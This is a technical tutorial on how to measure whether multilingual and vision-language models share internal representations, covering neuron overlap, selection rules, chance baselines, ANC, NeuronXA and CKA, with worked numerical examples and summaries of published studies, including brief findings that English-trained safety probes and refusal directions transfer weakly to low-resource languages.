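# How to measure whether a model shares representations across languages and across images and text

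## What it can mean for a representation to be shared

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes text in many languages, and a vision-language model processes both images and text. A representation is the pattern of numbers that a network computes from an input. Researchers ask whether such a model represents a meaning in one common way across languages and kinds of input, or keeps a separate representation for each.

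The usual example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same internal components for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These activated a component for largeness, which later stages turned into a word in the language of the question. Anthropic had earlier reported components in its Sonnet model that respond to images of a thing as well as to its name in many languages.

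Other groups use "shared" for quite different kinds of findings. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, point out that researchers have developed their measures of sharing largely in isolation, so when two measures disagree, it is unclear whether the models differ or only the measures do. Some of the confusion comes from the word "shared", which covers four different claims about the inside of a network. People often add a fifth claim, about behaviour, as if it followed from the other four.

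### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that update these vectors step by step. The numbers that a network computes on a given input are its activations. (Its weights, by contrast, stay the same from one input to the next.) At every token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If h is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is

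h′ = h + a + m,

where a comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other positions, and m comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, worked with two models of modest size: the residual stream has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and has 4,096 numbers and 32 layers in Aya-Expanse-8B.

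A neuron is one coordinate of the activations, usually a hidden unit of a feed-forward network. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results, called hidden units, by a second matrix.

A direction is any vector u in activation space. The dot product u·h, a weighted sum over all the coordinates, measures how strongly the activation h expresses that direction. A neuron is the special case in which one coordinate has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. A concept need not lie along such an axis, and there is good reason to expect that many don't. A space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if a little interference between them is acceptable. For example, suppose two neurons represent three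 concepts, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes for all three, but if only one concept is present at a time, the dot products still identify it, because they are about 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two. This arrangement, called superposition, is the standard explanation for why a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. To find a direction, researchers often train a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples which weighted sum best separates, say, true statements from false ones.

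Models process images with a vision encoder, a network that cuts each image into patches and turns them into vectors. Some systems feed these vectors into the residual stream of a language model. Others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, use separate image and text encoders and compare only their final outputs.

### Parallel data

Most of the measurements need inputs that have the same meaning but differ in language or modality. For languages, the common choice is FLORES-200, a translation benchmark from the project behind *No Language Left Behind* (2022). It contains 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects. *LingBench++* (2025) reports that professionals translated them into more than 200 languages. *GlotLID* (2023) lists 997 sentences for development, 1,012 in the "devtest" set that most studies use, and 992 that the project has not published. Holmström and colleagues, for instance,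 ran their measures on the devtest set in ten languages.

Translations do not match their originals perfectly. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) mentions systemic problems that earlier work had found in the FLORES sets for four African languages, and a poor translation makes a model appear to share less than it does. But translating from English may make a model appear to share more than it does, since the translated text can keep English phrasing and subject matter. Because of this concern, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote the test items for *CLM-Bench* in Chinese first and then in English.

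For images, the pairs are photographs and their captions, often from the MSCOCO dataset. A caption matches its photograph much less closely than a sentence matches its translation. The caption "a zebra in a field" doesn't specify the animal's pose, the light or the colour of the grass, so we shouldn't expect even an ideal model to produce the same activations for the caption and the photograph.

### Four claims, and transfer

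The table gives an instance of each claim.

| | "The opposite of small" in English and French | A photograph of a zebra and the word "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | The neurons that fire on "the opposite of small" also fire on "le contraire de petit". | The neurons that fire on the photograph also fire on the word. |
| Same geometry | "Small" lies closer to "tiny" than to "hot", and "petit" lies closer to "minuscule" than to "chaud". | Zebra photographs lie closer to horse photographs than to car photographs, and the three words have the same arrangement. |
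| Same directions | The direction that separates "small" from "large" also separates "petit" from "grand". | A direction learned from the word "zebra" picks out photographs of zebras. |
| Same causal work | Put the state for English "small" into a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "chaud", and the model answers "grand". | Put the state for the photograph where a text prompt had "horse", and the model goes on to mention stripes. |
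| Transfer (behaviour) | Training on antonym questions in English improves the answers in French. | Training on written facts about zebras improves the answers about zebra photographs. |

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the activation vectors at some layer for the two halves of pair i in a set of parallel pairs. A unit is shared if its values in xᵢ and yᵢ rise and fall together across pairs. Geometry is shared if xᵢ resembles xⱼ to the degree that yᵢ resembles yⱼ, which requires comparing x vectors only with other x vectors and y vectors only with other y vectors. A direction is shared if, for a single vector u, both u·xᵢ and u·yᵢ are high when a concept is present and low when it is absent. A causal role is shared if replacing the part of xᵢ that carries the concept with the corresponding part of yᵢ changes the output as a real change of input would.

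A model can easily use the same neurons for a concept in two languages without representing it along the same direction. Suppose "small" drives two neurons to (3, 1) and "petit" drives them to (1, 3). The same neurons respond, but the vectors point 53 degrees apart. Conversely, a concept spread thinly over thousands of coordinates may lie along the same direction in both languages even though no single neuron responds to it noticeably.

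*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of shared geometry without a shared direction. In a three-dimensional space, two true claims in English sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). The model's output depends only on the first coordinate, so it separates true from false perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). Every distance between two claims is the same as in English, but true and false claims now differ in the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output. As a result, both true and false claims score 4 or 6. Subtracting the Arabic mean and rotating the points by 90 degrees maps each claim onto its English counterpart.

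Ahmad and colleagues found something like this in real models. They put 1,500 factual claims to eight models in eight languages and scored the verdicts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Llama-3B scored 0.523 in Arabic. A linear probe on the same activations reached 0.871, so the activations contained information that the model's verdicts did not reflect. After the researchers shifted and rotated the Arabic activations towards the English ones at a few layers, the model's own verdicts rose to 0.841 on claims not used in the fitting. Llama-3B in Arabic was the worst case in the study. English led the other languages by only 0.046 on average, and by the probe's measure, a little more than half of that gap came from information missing from the activations, which no rotation can restore.

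The Arabic result also separates the presence of information from its causal work: a probe can find a direction that later layers ignore.

Transfer concerns what a model does after training, not how its activations look. Holmström and colleagues use it to check their measures but do not treat it as ground truth, because it also depends on the task format, the vocabulary two languages share, and how much of the target language was in the pretraining data. A model can also behave the same way in two languages without a common representation, for example when it has learned a fact separately from English and French text. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ifergan and colleagues that consistent factual answers across languages do not necessarily imply shared representations. Shared representations do not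 guarantee transfer either, since a model may compute the right content and still fail to express it in the target language.

### Displaced regions of one space

Activations for French and English may lie in different places and still encode content in the same way. In the simplest case, each activation is the sum of a content part and a language part. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes the activation for "the capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the activation for the Dutch phrase as the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. If this is right, a blend of the two activations should still contain the full Ottawa part. In the paper's tests on capital cities, accuracy with blended activations stayed roughly the same as in the two original languages, while the language of the answer changed.

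The language offset is the part of an activation that is specific to the language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes it from parallel text as the mean activation for one language minus the average of these means over all languages. Because the sentences have the same content in every language, the subtraction should cancel the content and leave the offset. Subtracting one activation from another in the same language cancels the offset instead, and *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) uses this to compare relations between concepts across 135 languages.

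The offset strongly affects some measurements and has no effect on others. If "small" and "large" are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and "petit" and "grand" are at (1, 5) and (−1, 5), the step from small to large is the same in both languages. But the nearest neighbour of "petit" is its opposite, "grand", rather than its translation, "small".

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found a similar structure in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they defined a subspace by the mean of the model's activations and their main directions of variation. After they subtracted the means, the languages differed in the middle layers by no more than a rotation of about five degrees would produce. The means held information about which language the text was in. When they shifted activations by the difference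 between two languages' means and projected them onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the target language rose from 10% to 47%.

Images and text show a similar displacement, called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it in CLIP as the difference between the mean image vector and the mean caption vector. CLIP's output vectors all have length 1, and on 5,000 MSCOCO pairs the difference had length 0.82. The gap can remain even though training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product, for vectors of length 1) between an image and its caption, because the training loss depends only on differences between similarities. The loss falls when the right caption scores above the wrong ones, so the right caption can be far from the image as long as the wrong ones are farther.

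Researchers disagree about why the gap arises. Liang and colleagues trace it to the encoders' random initial weights, which confine each encoder's outputs to a different narrow cone, and say that training then keeps the cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the loss, insufficient training, and pairs in which one half carries more information than the other. It also notes that closing the gap after training can make a model perform worse, so the gap is not simply noise to be removed.

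### One model or two

Within one model, English and French pass through the same weights, so neuron 17 in a given layer is the same neuron for both, and all four claims make sense without further work. Between two separately trained models, the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If the hidden units of a feed-forward network are reordered, and its two matrices are reordered to match, the network still computes the same function. Claims that two models share a unit or a direction therefore require fitting a map from one space to the other. Only the claim about geometry needs no map, because each similarity is computed within a single model's space.

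Fitting a map between two spaces can create the agreement it is meant to measure. An unrestricted linear map between two spaces of 3,584 dimensions has about 12.8 million free parameters, enough to send 1,012 linearly independent sentence vectors exactly onto any targets, so a close fit is evidence of a shared representation only if it also holds on new pairs. A rotation is a much stricter test because it preserves every distance. Ahmad and colleagues tried both kinds of map within single models, and the unrestricted map made verdicts worse than they were with no correction.

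Matching only after a rotation therefore means different things in the two settings. Between two models, it is the best match one could expect. Between two languages inside one model, it means the model does not use the same directions for both.

CLIP falls between a single model and two separate models. Its training gives the image and text encoders common output coordinates, so a direction in the output space can apply to both photographs and captions. The encoders' hidden layers don't share coordinates in this way. When a language model receives image vectors in its residual stream, the same model processes both images and text from that point on.

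### Probes, safety findings and edits

Developers do most safety training and most interpretability work on English text. Whether the results hold in Swahili or for images depends on which kind of sharing the model has.

A probe trained in one language works in another only if the direction it learned also separates the same classes there. Balani and Panda trained a probe on English prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to Swahili. Its AUROC was 0.991 when the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which looks like near-perfect sharing. It was only 0.786 when the harmless requests were worded like harmful ones, while the English score stayed at 0.997. Much of the apparent sharing was sensitivity to wording. The prompts were machine translations, but translation quality alone does not explain the drop, since the score fell by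 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese at about the same translation quality score.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction, the average difference between a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts, reappears in four African languages. Less than 10% reappeared for most combinations of model and language. In Llama, about 27% reappeared in Swahili, but in two other models the Swahili difference pointed slightly the opposite way. A safeguard that acts along the English direction would have little to act on where the overlap is so low.

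Edits to stored facts make a further demand. The methods that Verma and colleagues studied treat the hidden units of a feed-forward network as a key, k, and change the second matrix so that the key for an English prompt retrieves a new answer. In the simplest of these methods, a translated prompt with key k₂ receives only a fraction α of the change written for the English key k₁:

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁),

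where C records how keys usually vary. Identical keys give α = 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. The edits behaved accordingly. With AlphaEdit, the method that worked best in English on one set of facts, the new answer became likelier than the old in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu. Verma and colleagues are careful about what such a failure implies, since the layer that an editor changes need not be the layer where the model keeps the fact. A failed edit is evidence against shared keys at that layer, and the languages may still share a representation elsewhere in the network.

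## Neuron overlap: do the same units respond?

The most literal test of sharing is whether the same neurons respond to the same meaning in two languages. Researchers select a set of neurons for each language and count how many the sets have in common. The selection usually matters more than the count, because some selection rules are designed to find neurons that languages share and others to find neurons that they don't.

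### Selecting the neurons

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a rule that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds neurons that respond mainly to one language or a few. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, applied it to 18 languages. For a given neuron, let p(l) be the share of tokens in language l on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each p(l) by the sum over all languages gives proportions q(l) that add up to 1, and the neuron's score is their entropy:

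LAPE = −Σ q(l) log q(l).

The entropy is high when a neuron fires equally often in every language and low when its firing is concentrated in a few. With three languages, a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in each language has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. If it fires on 60% of French tokens but only 2% of tokens in each of the other two languages, its entropy is about 0.28. Rahmanisa and colleagues discarded neurons whose activation probability never exceeded the 95th percentile, then selected those in the lowest 1% of entropy scores.

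LAPE therefore selects for neurons that most languages do not share. If the French and Swahili sets overlap little, that is largely a result of the selection rule rather than a finding about the model.

Concept expertise starts from a meaning instead. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, took 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", from English Wikipedia sentences with labelled senses. For each sense they used 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them all. A neuron's score on a sentence is its highest activation on any token. They measured how well these scores predict the concept using average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the sentences from highest score to lowest, found the share of sentences down to each one containing the concept that also contain it, and averaged these shares.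 If three sentences contain the concept and rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92. If a neuron's scores are unrelated to the concept, its average precision is roughly the proportion of sentences that contain the concept. The 500 neurons with the highest average precision are the "experts" for that concept in that language.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, select neurons by the effect of removing them. If T(h) is a layer's output and T₋ₙ(h) is its output with neuron n set to zero, the neuron's importance for a text is the length of the difference, ‖T₋ₙ(h) − T(h)‖. A neuron counts as French if its importance reaches a threshold on every text in a French corpus. A hidden unit adds its activation times a fixed weight vector to the layer's output, so its importance at each token can be computed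 directly as the size of the activation times the length of that vector. The rule measures how much a neuron contributes, regardless of what the contribution represents, so a neuron that contributes heavily to all text could qualify for every language.

The neurons that Zhao and colleagues found do affect the model's performance. Disabling about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna-7B cut its average score on summarising news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37. Disabling the same number of random neurons left the score at 26.7, but this is a weak control if most neurons contribute little to any given text. Comparing the effects across languages is more informative. Disabling only the language-specific neurons in the early layers lowered reading comprehension by 0.5 points in English and by 7.9 points in other languages.

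### Counting the common neurons

Let A and B be the sets of neurons selected in two languages, and |A ∩ B| the number they have in common. Researchers turn this number into a score in three ways:

- Intersection over k, |A ∩ B| / k, where both sets contain exactly k neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank use this with k = 500.
- The Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which divides by the number of neurons in either set.
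- Intersection over one language's set, |A ∩ B| / |A|.

If every set has the same size, the three scores rank language pairs in the same order. But a threshold may select many more neurons in one language than in another. In the invented example below, a threshold selects 100 neurons for English, while intersection over k uses only the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each language.

| Compared with English | Neurons selected | In common with English | In common among the top 20 | Over k = 20 | Jaccard | Over the language's own set |
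|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60 | 30 | 12 | 60% | 23% | 50% |
| French | 100 | 40 | 6 | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Swahili | 20 | 18 | 4 | 20% | 18% | 90% |

An overlap percentage means little without its denominator, because the choice of denominator can change which language looks closest to English. Here German is closest by intersection over k, French by the Jaccard index, and Swahili by the share of its own set. The direction of the comparison also matters, since 90% of the Swahili neurons are also English neurons, but only 18% of the English neurons are also Swahili ones.

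### What chance would give

If the two sets were random draws of k neurons from the same N, each neuron in one set would have a k/N chance of being in the other, so the expected share in common would be k/N. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 feed-forward layers with 14,336 hidden units each, or 458,752 in all. Two random sets of 500 would share about 0.1% of their members, or about half a neuron on average.

This baseline can change how results compare. Riemenschneider and Frank found that any two languages shared about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. BLOOM-560M has roughly 98,000 hidden units, so random sets would share about 0.5%, and the result is over 30 times that. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) found a similar overlap, about 20% of the top 50 neurons for grammatical categories such as tense. However,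 those neurons were chosen from the outputs of a model's last layer, which has only 768 coordinates in two of the three models. Random sets would share 6.5% there, so the result is only about three times chance.

Random draws are too lenient a baseline, however, because neurons differ greatly in how readily they respond. If 400 of the 458,752 neurons fired on nearly every token of any text, the 500 most active neurons in each language would include those 400, and any two languages would overlap by at least 80%. That is more than 700 times the chance level, but it would not be evidence of shared meaning.

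A better baseline is the overlap for mismatched concepts, such as the experts for "earthquake" in Spanish and the experts for "joy" in Chinese. Neurons that respond to almost everything raise this overlap and the overlap for matching concepts equally, so the difference between the two is due to the concept itself. If matching concepts overlapped by 17% and mismatched ones by 12%, only five percentage points would be evidence of a shared concept. Riemenschneider and Frank do not report this comparison. Their selection rule excludes neurons that fire equally on all sentences, since these have low average precision, but it can't exclude a neuron that responds to something broader than the concept.

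The study uses translations of the same sentences in every language. If the earthquake sentences happen to contain more numbers than the others, a neuron that detects digits will look like an earthquake expert in every language, and even a comparison with mismatched concepts would not reveal the error. Choosing the sentences separately in each language would reduce this risk, though not if texts about earthquakes contain more numbers everywhere.

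### Grammar in 43 languages

Stańczak and colleagues asked whether models encode grammatical categories in the same coordinates across languages. They used text from 43 languages with grammatical labels on each word, and tested 14 categories in m-BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each language and category, they trained a probe to predict the label, such as singular or plural, from subsets of the last layer's coordinates. They then chose 50 coordinates by greedy search, adding at each step the one that most improved the prediction. No dictionary form appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising vocabulary.

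Greedy search may understate overlap. If two coordinates carry the same information, once the search has chosen one, the other adds nothing. The search might pick the first in Finnish and the second in Turkish, even though each coordinate behaves the same way in both languages.

The researchers tested each overlap against random draws and corrected for multiple comparisons. The table gives the share of language pairs with a significant overlap for some of the categories.

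| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Many pairs show no significant overlap, even though the average overlap is three times chance, because the test corrects for 666 pairs. Two random sets of 50 coordinates out of 768 share about three, and an overlap of seven or more would be significant in a single test. At its strictest step, the correction raises the threshold to about 12, while the average overlap is around 10. A non-significant result here is therefore weak evidence that two languages use different coordinates.

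Overlap was higher between languages of the same branch, such as Slavic, and for languages with more training data. It tended to be lower for categories with many possible values. Stańczak and colleagues also report less overlap in XLM-R-large than in XLM-R-base, and suggest that a smaller model must reuse its neurons more. At least part of the drop occurs because XLM-R-large has more coordinates to choose from (1,024), which lowers chance overlap from 6.5% to 4.9%. But for number and part of speech, the larger model has more language pairs with significant overlap.

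### How overlap grows during training

Riemenschneider and Frank tracked BLOOM-560M through pre-training. At step 1,000, a neuron's expertise for a concept in one language was weakly related to its expertise for that concept in another. The relation was much stronger by step 100,000 and barely changed afterwards. Early layers had many expert neurons but little overlap between languages, probably because neurons there respond to particular words. Overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. It was higher among languages in the Latin script than between those languages and the rest. But it was also high among four Dravidian languages of India that each have their own script, so a shared script cannot be the whole explanation.

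They then tested whether the experts affect what the model writes. They took the 500 experts for a concept in Spanish, fixed each at its median activation on Spanish sentences with the concept, and let the model generate text from an empty prompt. The model mostly wrote in Spanish at step 10,000 but mostly in English at step 400,000. One published example from the later step begins with strong earthquakes in Japan. So the neurons seem to have stopped encoding the language but still encode the topic. The evidence about language is stronger, because the researchers ran a language detector on 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts. They support the claim about topic only with examples, and one of these, from the Chinese earthquake experts, drifts into temperature readings.

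### Comparing all the neurons at once

Del and Fishel (2022) avoid selection altogether with average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For neuron j, let r(j) be the correlation between its activations on n sentences in one language and its activations on their translations. With d neurons,

ANC = (1/d) Σ |r(j)|.

A correlation ignores a neuron's average level, so a constant offset between French and English doesn't affect the score. ANC also takes the absolute value of each correlation, which is harder to justify. If half the neurons have a correlation of 0.6 and the other half −0.6, ANC is 0.6, the same as if all of them had a correlation of 0.6, even though half the neurons tend to rise in French when they fall in English. Within one model this is a disagreement, because later layers apply the same weights to a neuron's activation whatever the language. The plain average of the correlations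 is zero in this example, so reporting it next to ANC solves the problem and needs no extra measurements.

The absolute value also keeps the score above zero for unrelated activations, because positive and negative chance correlations can't cancel. With n sentences, the expected score is then about 0.8/√n, which is 0.08 for 100 sentences and 0.025 for the 1,012 in the FLORES devtest set. Sentence length may raise the score further, because translations of long sentences tend to be long too, so any neuron sensitive to length will correlate. Shuffling the pairs reveals the effect of chance, but detecting the effect of length requires shuffling only among sentences of similar length.

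*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses every feed-forward neuron but compares whole patterns of activity. Its method, NeuronXA, records a 1 for each neuron whose activation is above zero at a token and a 0 otherwise. It averages these values over the sentence to get one vector, giving more weight to later tokens because their activations depend on more of the sentence. The score is the share of English sentences and their translations whose vectors have a higher cosine similarity to each other than either has to any other sentence's vector in the other language. A variant uses the size of each activation instead of ones and zeros.

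The score is defined by comparing matched sentence pairs with mismatched ones. A neuron that fires on everything raises the similarity of both, so it can't produce a high score by itself. Huang and colleagues put the probability that a random pair passes at 1/(2n − 1), which is 0.5% for the 100 sentence pairs they use. They find that the score is highest in the middle layers and lowest at both ends of the network.

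One study compared measures by scoring how well each language aligned with English in seven models, then correlating these scores with the models' accuracy in each language. One measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another.

| Average correlation with | NeuronXA, on or off | NeuronXA, size | ANC | CKA |
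|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on three multilingual benchmarks | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.760 |
| Two tests of cross-lingual transfer | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.680 |

Both neuron measures correlate with performance much more strongly than CKA does, but they differ little from each other. On transfer, NeuronXA's average correlation is only 0.006 higher than ANC's. It is higher on a test of logical inference (0.943 against 0.863) and lower on a test of factual knowledge (0.776 against 0.845). The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B may contain a copying error, because the values for ANC and CKA are identical on the two transfer tests. None of these correlations shows that shared neurons cause good performance. When a language has plenty of training data, its representations probably align better with English and the model probably answers more questions correctly in it, so the amount of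 data could produce both.

### Neurons for pictures and words

The best-known claim about single neurons responding across kinds of input comes from OpenAI. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several visual forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". These responses affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

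All of these inputs were images, however, and the neurons belong to CLIP's image encoder. The finding shows that one encoder responds similarly to a written word and the thing it names. It does not show that the image and text encoders have neurons in common, and asking whether they do hardly makes sense because their hidden layers don't share coordinates.

Counting shared neurons makes sense in a language model that receives image vectors in its residual stream. Researchers can select the neurons that respond to photographs and those that respond to captions, then compare the two sets. But a photograph may occupy hundreds of positions and its caption only ten, so selecting neurons by their highest activation at any position will favour the photograph. The baseline should therefore pair photographs with the wrong captions, because random sets of neurons would not reflect this difference in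 length.

### Does overlap predict transfer?

Mondal and colleagues (2025) argue that language-specific neurons do not facilitate cross-lingual transfer. Rahmanisa and colleagues similarly found that raising the activations of LAPE neurons reliably pushed models towards the chosen language but rarely helped them solve tasks in other languages. On a test of what pronouns refer to, amplifying a language's own neurons raised the accuracy of SeaLLMs-7B by 1.3 points on average, while amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 6.7.

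We can learn little about shared neurons from these results, because LAPE is designed to exclude most of them. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the shared neurons instead. They selected the most frequently active neurons in each language and used the overlap to choose a bridge language. They then named that language in the prompt when asking a model to translate a word from, say, Arabic into Hebrew. In Llama 3, adding English as a bridge raised accuracy on that pair from 47.0% to 64.5%.

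Much of the benefit comes from using any bridge language. On the 12 language pairs that do not include English, the method of Xu and colleagues improved Llama 3's accuracy by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 8.9 for always using English and 8.4 for choosing the bridge by the Jaccard index. In Mistral-7B, always using English gave the largest gain, 5.0 points, compared with 4.1 for Xu and colleagues' method and 2.4 for the Jaccard index, so it beat both overlap-based methods. These experiments also concern prompting and do not test whether training in one language improves performance in another.

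The more general link between overlap and transfer is a correlation. Stańczak and colleagues point out that overlap tends to be high when languages are related and data is plentiful, and both factors are also known to improve transfer. Shared neurons might make transfer possible, or overlap and transfer might both result from good training in similar languages. None of these studies separates the two explanations.

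### Common neurons without common meaning, and the reverse

A neuron can be selected for two languages but respond to different concepts in each. Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of English tokens, all in weather reports, and on 10% of Swahili tokens, all in football reports. A rule based on firing frequency would count it as shared. Concept expertise would not, because the neuron's activations rank weather sentences highly only in English, and ANC on translated sentences would give it a correlation near zero. High overlap is therefore better evidence of shared meaning when neurons are selected by concept than when they are selected only by language.

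The opposite error, missing a representation that is shared, is harder to avoid. Suppose that a concept raises each of 10,000 neurons by 0.1 in both English and Finnish, and that each neuron also varies independently from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron's activation is higher for a sentence with the concept than for one without it only 53% of the time. Since all the neurons are equally informative, noise determines which 500 rank highest in each language, and the two sets overlap by about 5%, the level expected by chance. But the concept raises the sum of all 10,000 activations by 1,000, and the standard deviation of that sum is only 100. A probe trained on English sentences would find this direction and would almost perfectly separate Finnish sentences with the concept from those without it.

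## CKA: do the same inputs count as similar?

Even when a concept is spread across so many neurons that no single one reveals it, it still affects which sentences have similar activations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures sharing by comparing these similarities across languages. It is high when sentences that have similar activations in English also have similar activations when translated into French. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare separately trained networks, in which neurons with the same index need not correspond. Other researchers then applied it to two languages inside one model.

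### From activations to a score

Let X hold the activations for n English sentences, with one row per sentence and one column per neuron. Let Y hold the activations for their French translations, in the same order. Each row is usually the average over a sentence's tokens. The first step is to centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from that column.

After centring, XXᵀ is an n × n table whose entry for sentences i and j is the dot product of their English activations. YYᵀ is the same table for French. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers. To compute it, multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list. The sum of products equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which can be rearranged as tr(YᵀXXᵀY), the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. Writing ‖·‖ for the square root of a matrix's sum of squared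 entries gives

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here are invented activations of two neurons for three sentences.

| Sentence | English | English, centred | French | French, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (6, 8) | (−1, 1) |
| The dog is asleep | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | (8, 8) | (1, 1) |
| Prices rose | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | (7, 5) | (0, −2) |

In English, the dot products of the three sentences with themselves are 2, 2 and 4. The dot product of cat and dog is 0, and the dot product of either one with prices is −2. The French dot products are identical. Each table's squared entries add up to 40, and so do the products of matching entries, so CKA is 40 / (√40 × √40) = 1.

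The formula gives the same answer when computed from the neurons. The first English neuron has a dot product of 0 with the first French neuron and 6 with the second. The second English neuron has a dot product of −2 with the first French neuron and 0 with the second. The squares of these four dot products add up to 40 again. But each neuron is uncorrelated with itself across the two languages, so the average neuron-wise correlation is 0 on the same data.

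If we pair the English cat sentence with the French prices sentence, and the English prices sentence with the French cat sentence, the products add up to 28 and CKA is still 0.70. Sentences paired with the wrong translations can therefore get a score that sounds high.

### What the score ignores

Three kinds of change leave CKA exactly as it was, and each limits what a high score can show.

- **Shifts.** Centring removes any constant difference between the languages. CKA therefore can't show that French and English activations occupy the same region, and the gap between image and caption vectors has no effect on it.
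- **Uniform scaling.** If every French activation shrinks to a tenth of its size, CKA doesn't change. A later layer that responds only above a fixed threshold might stop responding altogether.
- **Rotations.** Turning all the French activations together preserves every dot product between sentences. A high score therefore can't show that the two languages use the same neurons or directions.

CKA can be 1 even when the two languages have no direction in common. Suppose each centred French activation is the negative of the English one. The dot products don't change, so CKA is 1, but every direction along which "cat" scores high in English gives it a low score in French. The Arabic fact-checking example from Ahmad and colleagues also has a CKA of 1, since it differs from the English one only by a shift and a quarter turn.

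Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotations and reflections because these include every reordering of a network's neurons.

### CCA, SVCCA and multilingual BERT

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It finds the weighted sum of English neurons and the weighted sum of French neurons that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is an average of these correlations. It stays the same under every invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives every representation the same score once there are at least as many neurons as inputs, provided the activations are linearly independent. With 4,096 neurons and 1,012 sentences, CCA then can't distinguish similar representations from dissimilar ones. SVCCA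 reduces the problem by first discarding the directions with little variance, and PWCCA by giving more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

Kornblith and colleagues took ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network by picking the most similar layer. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with the CCA measures. The difference was much smaller in transformers, where all the measures worked reasonably well.

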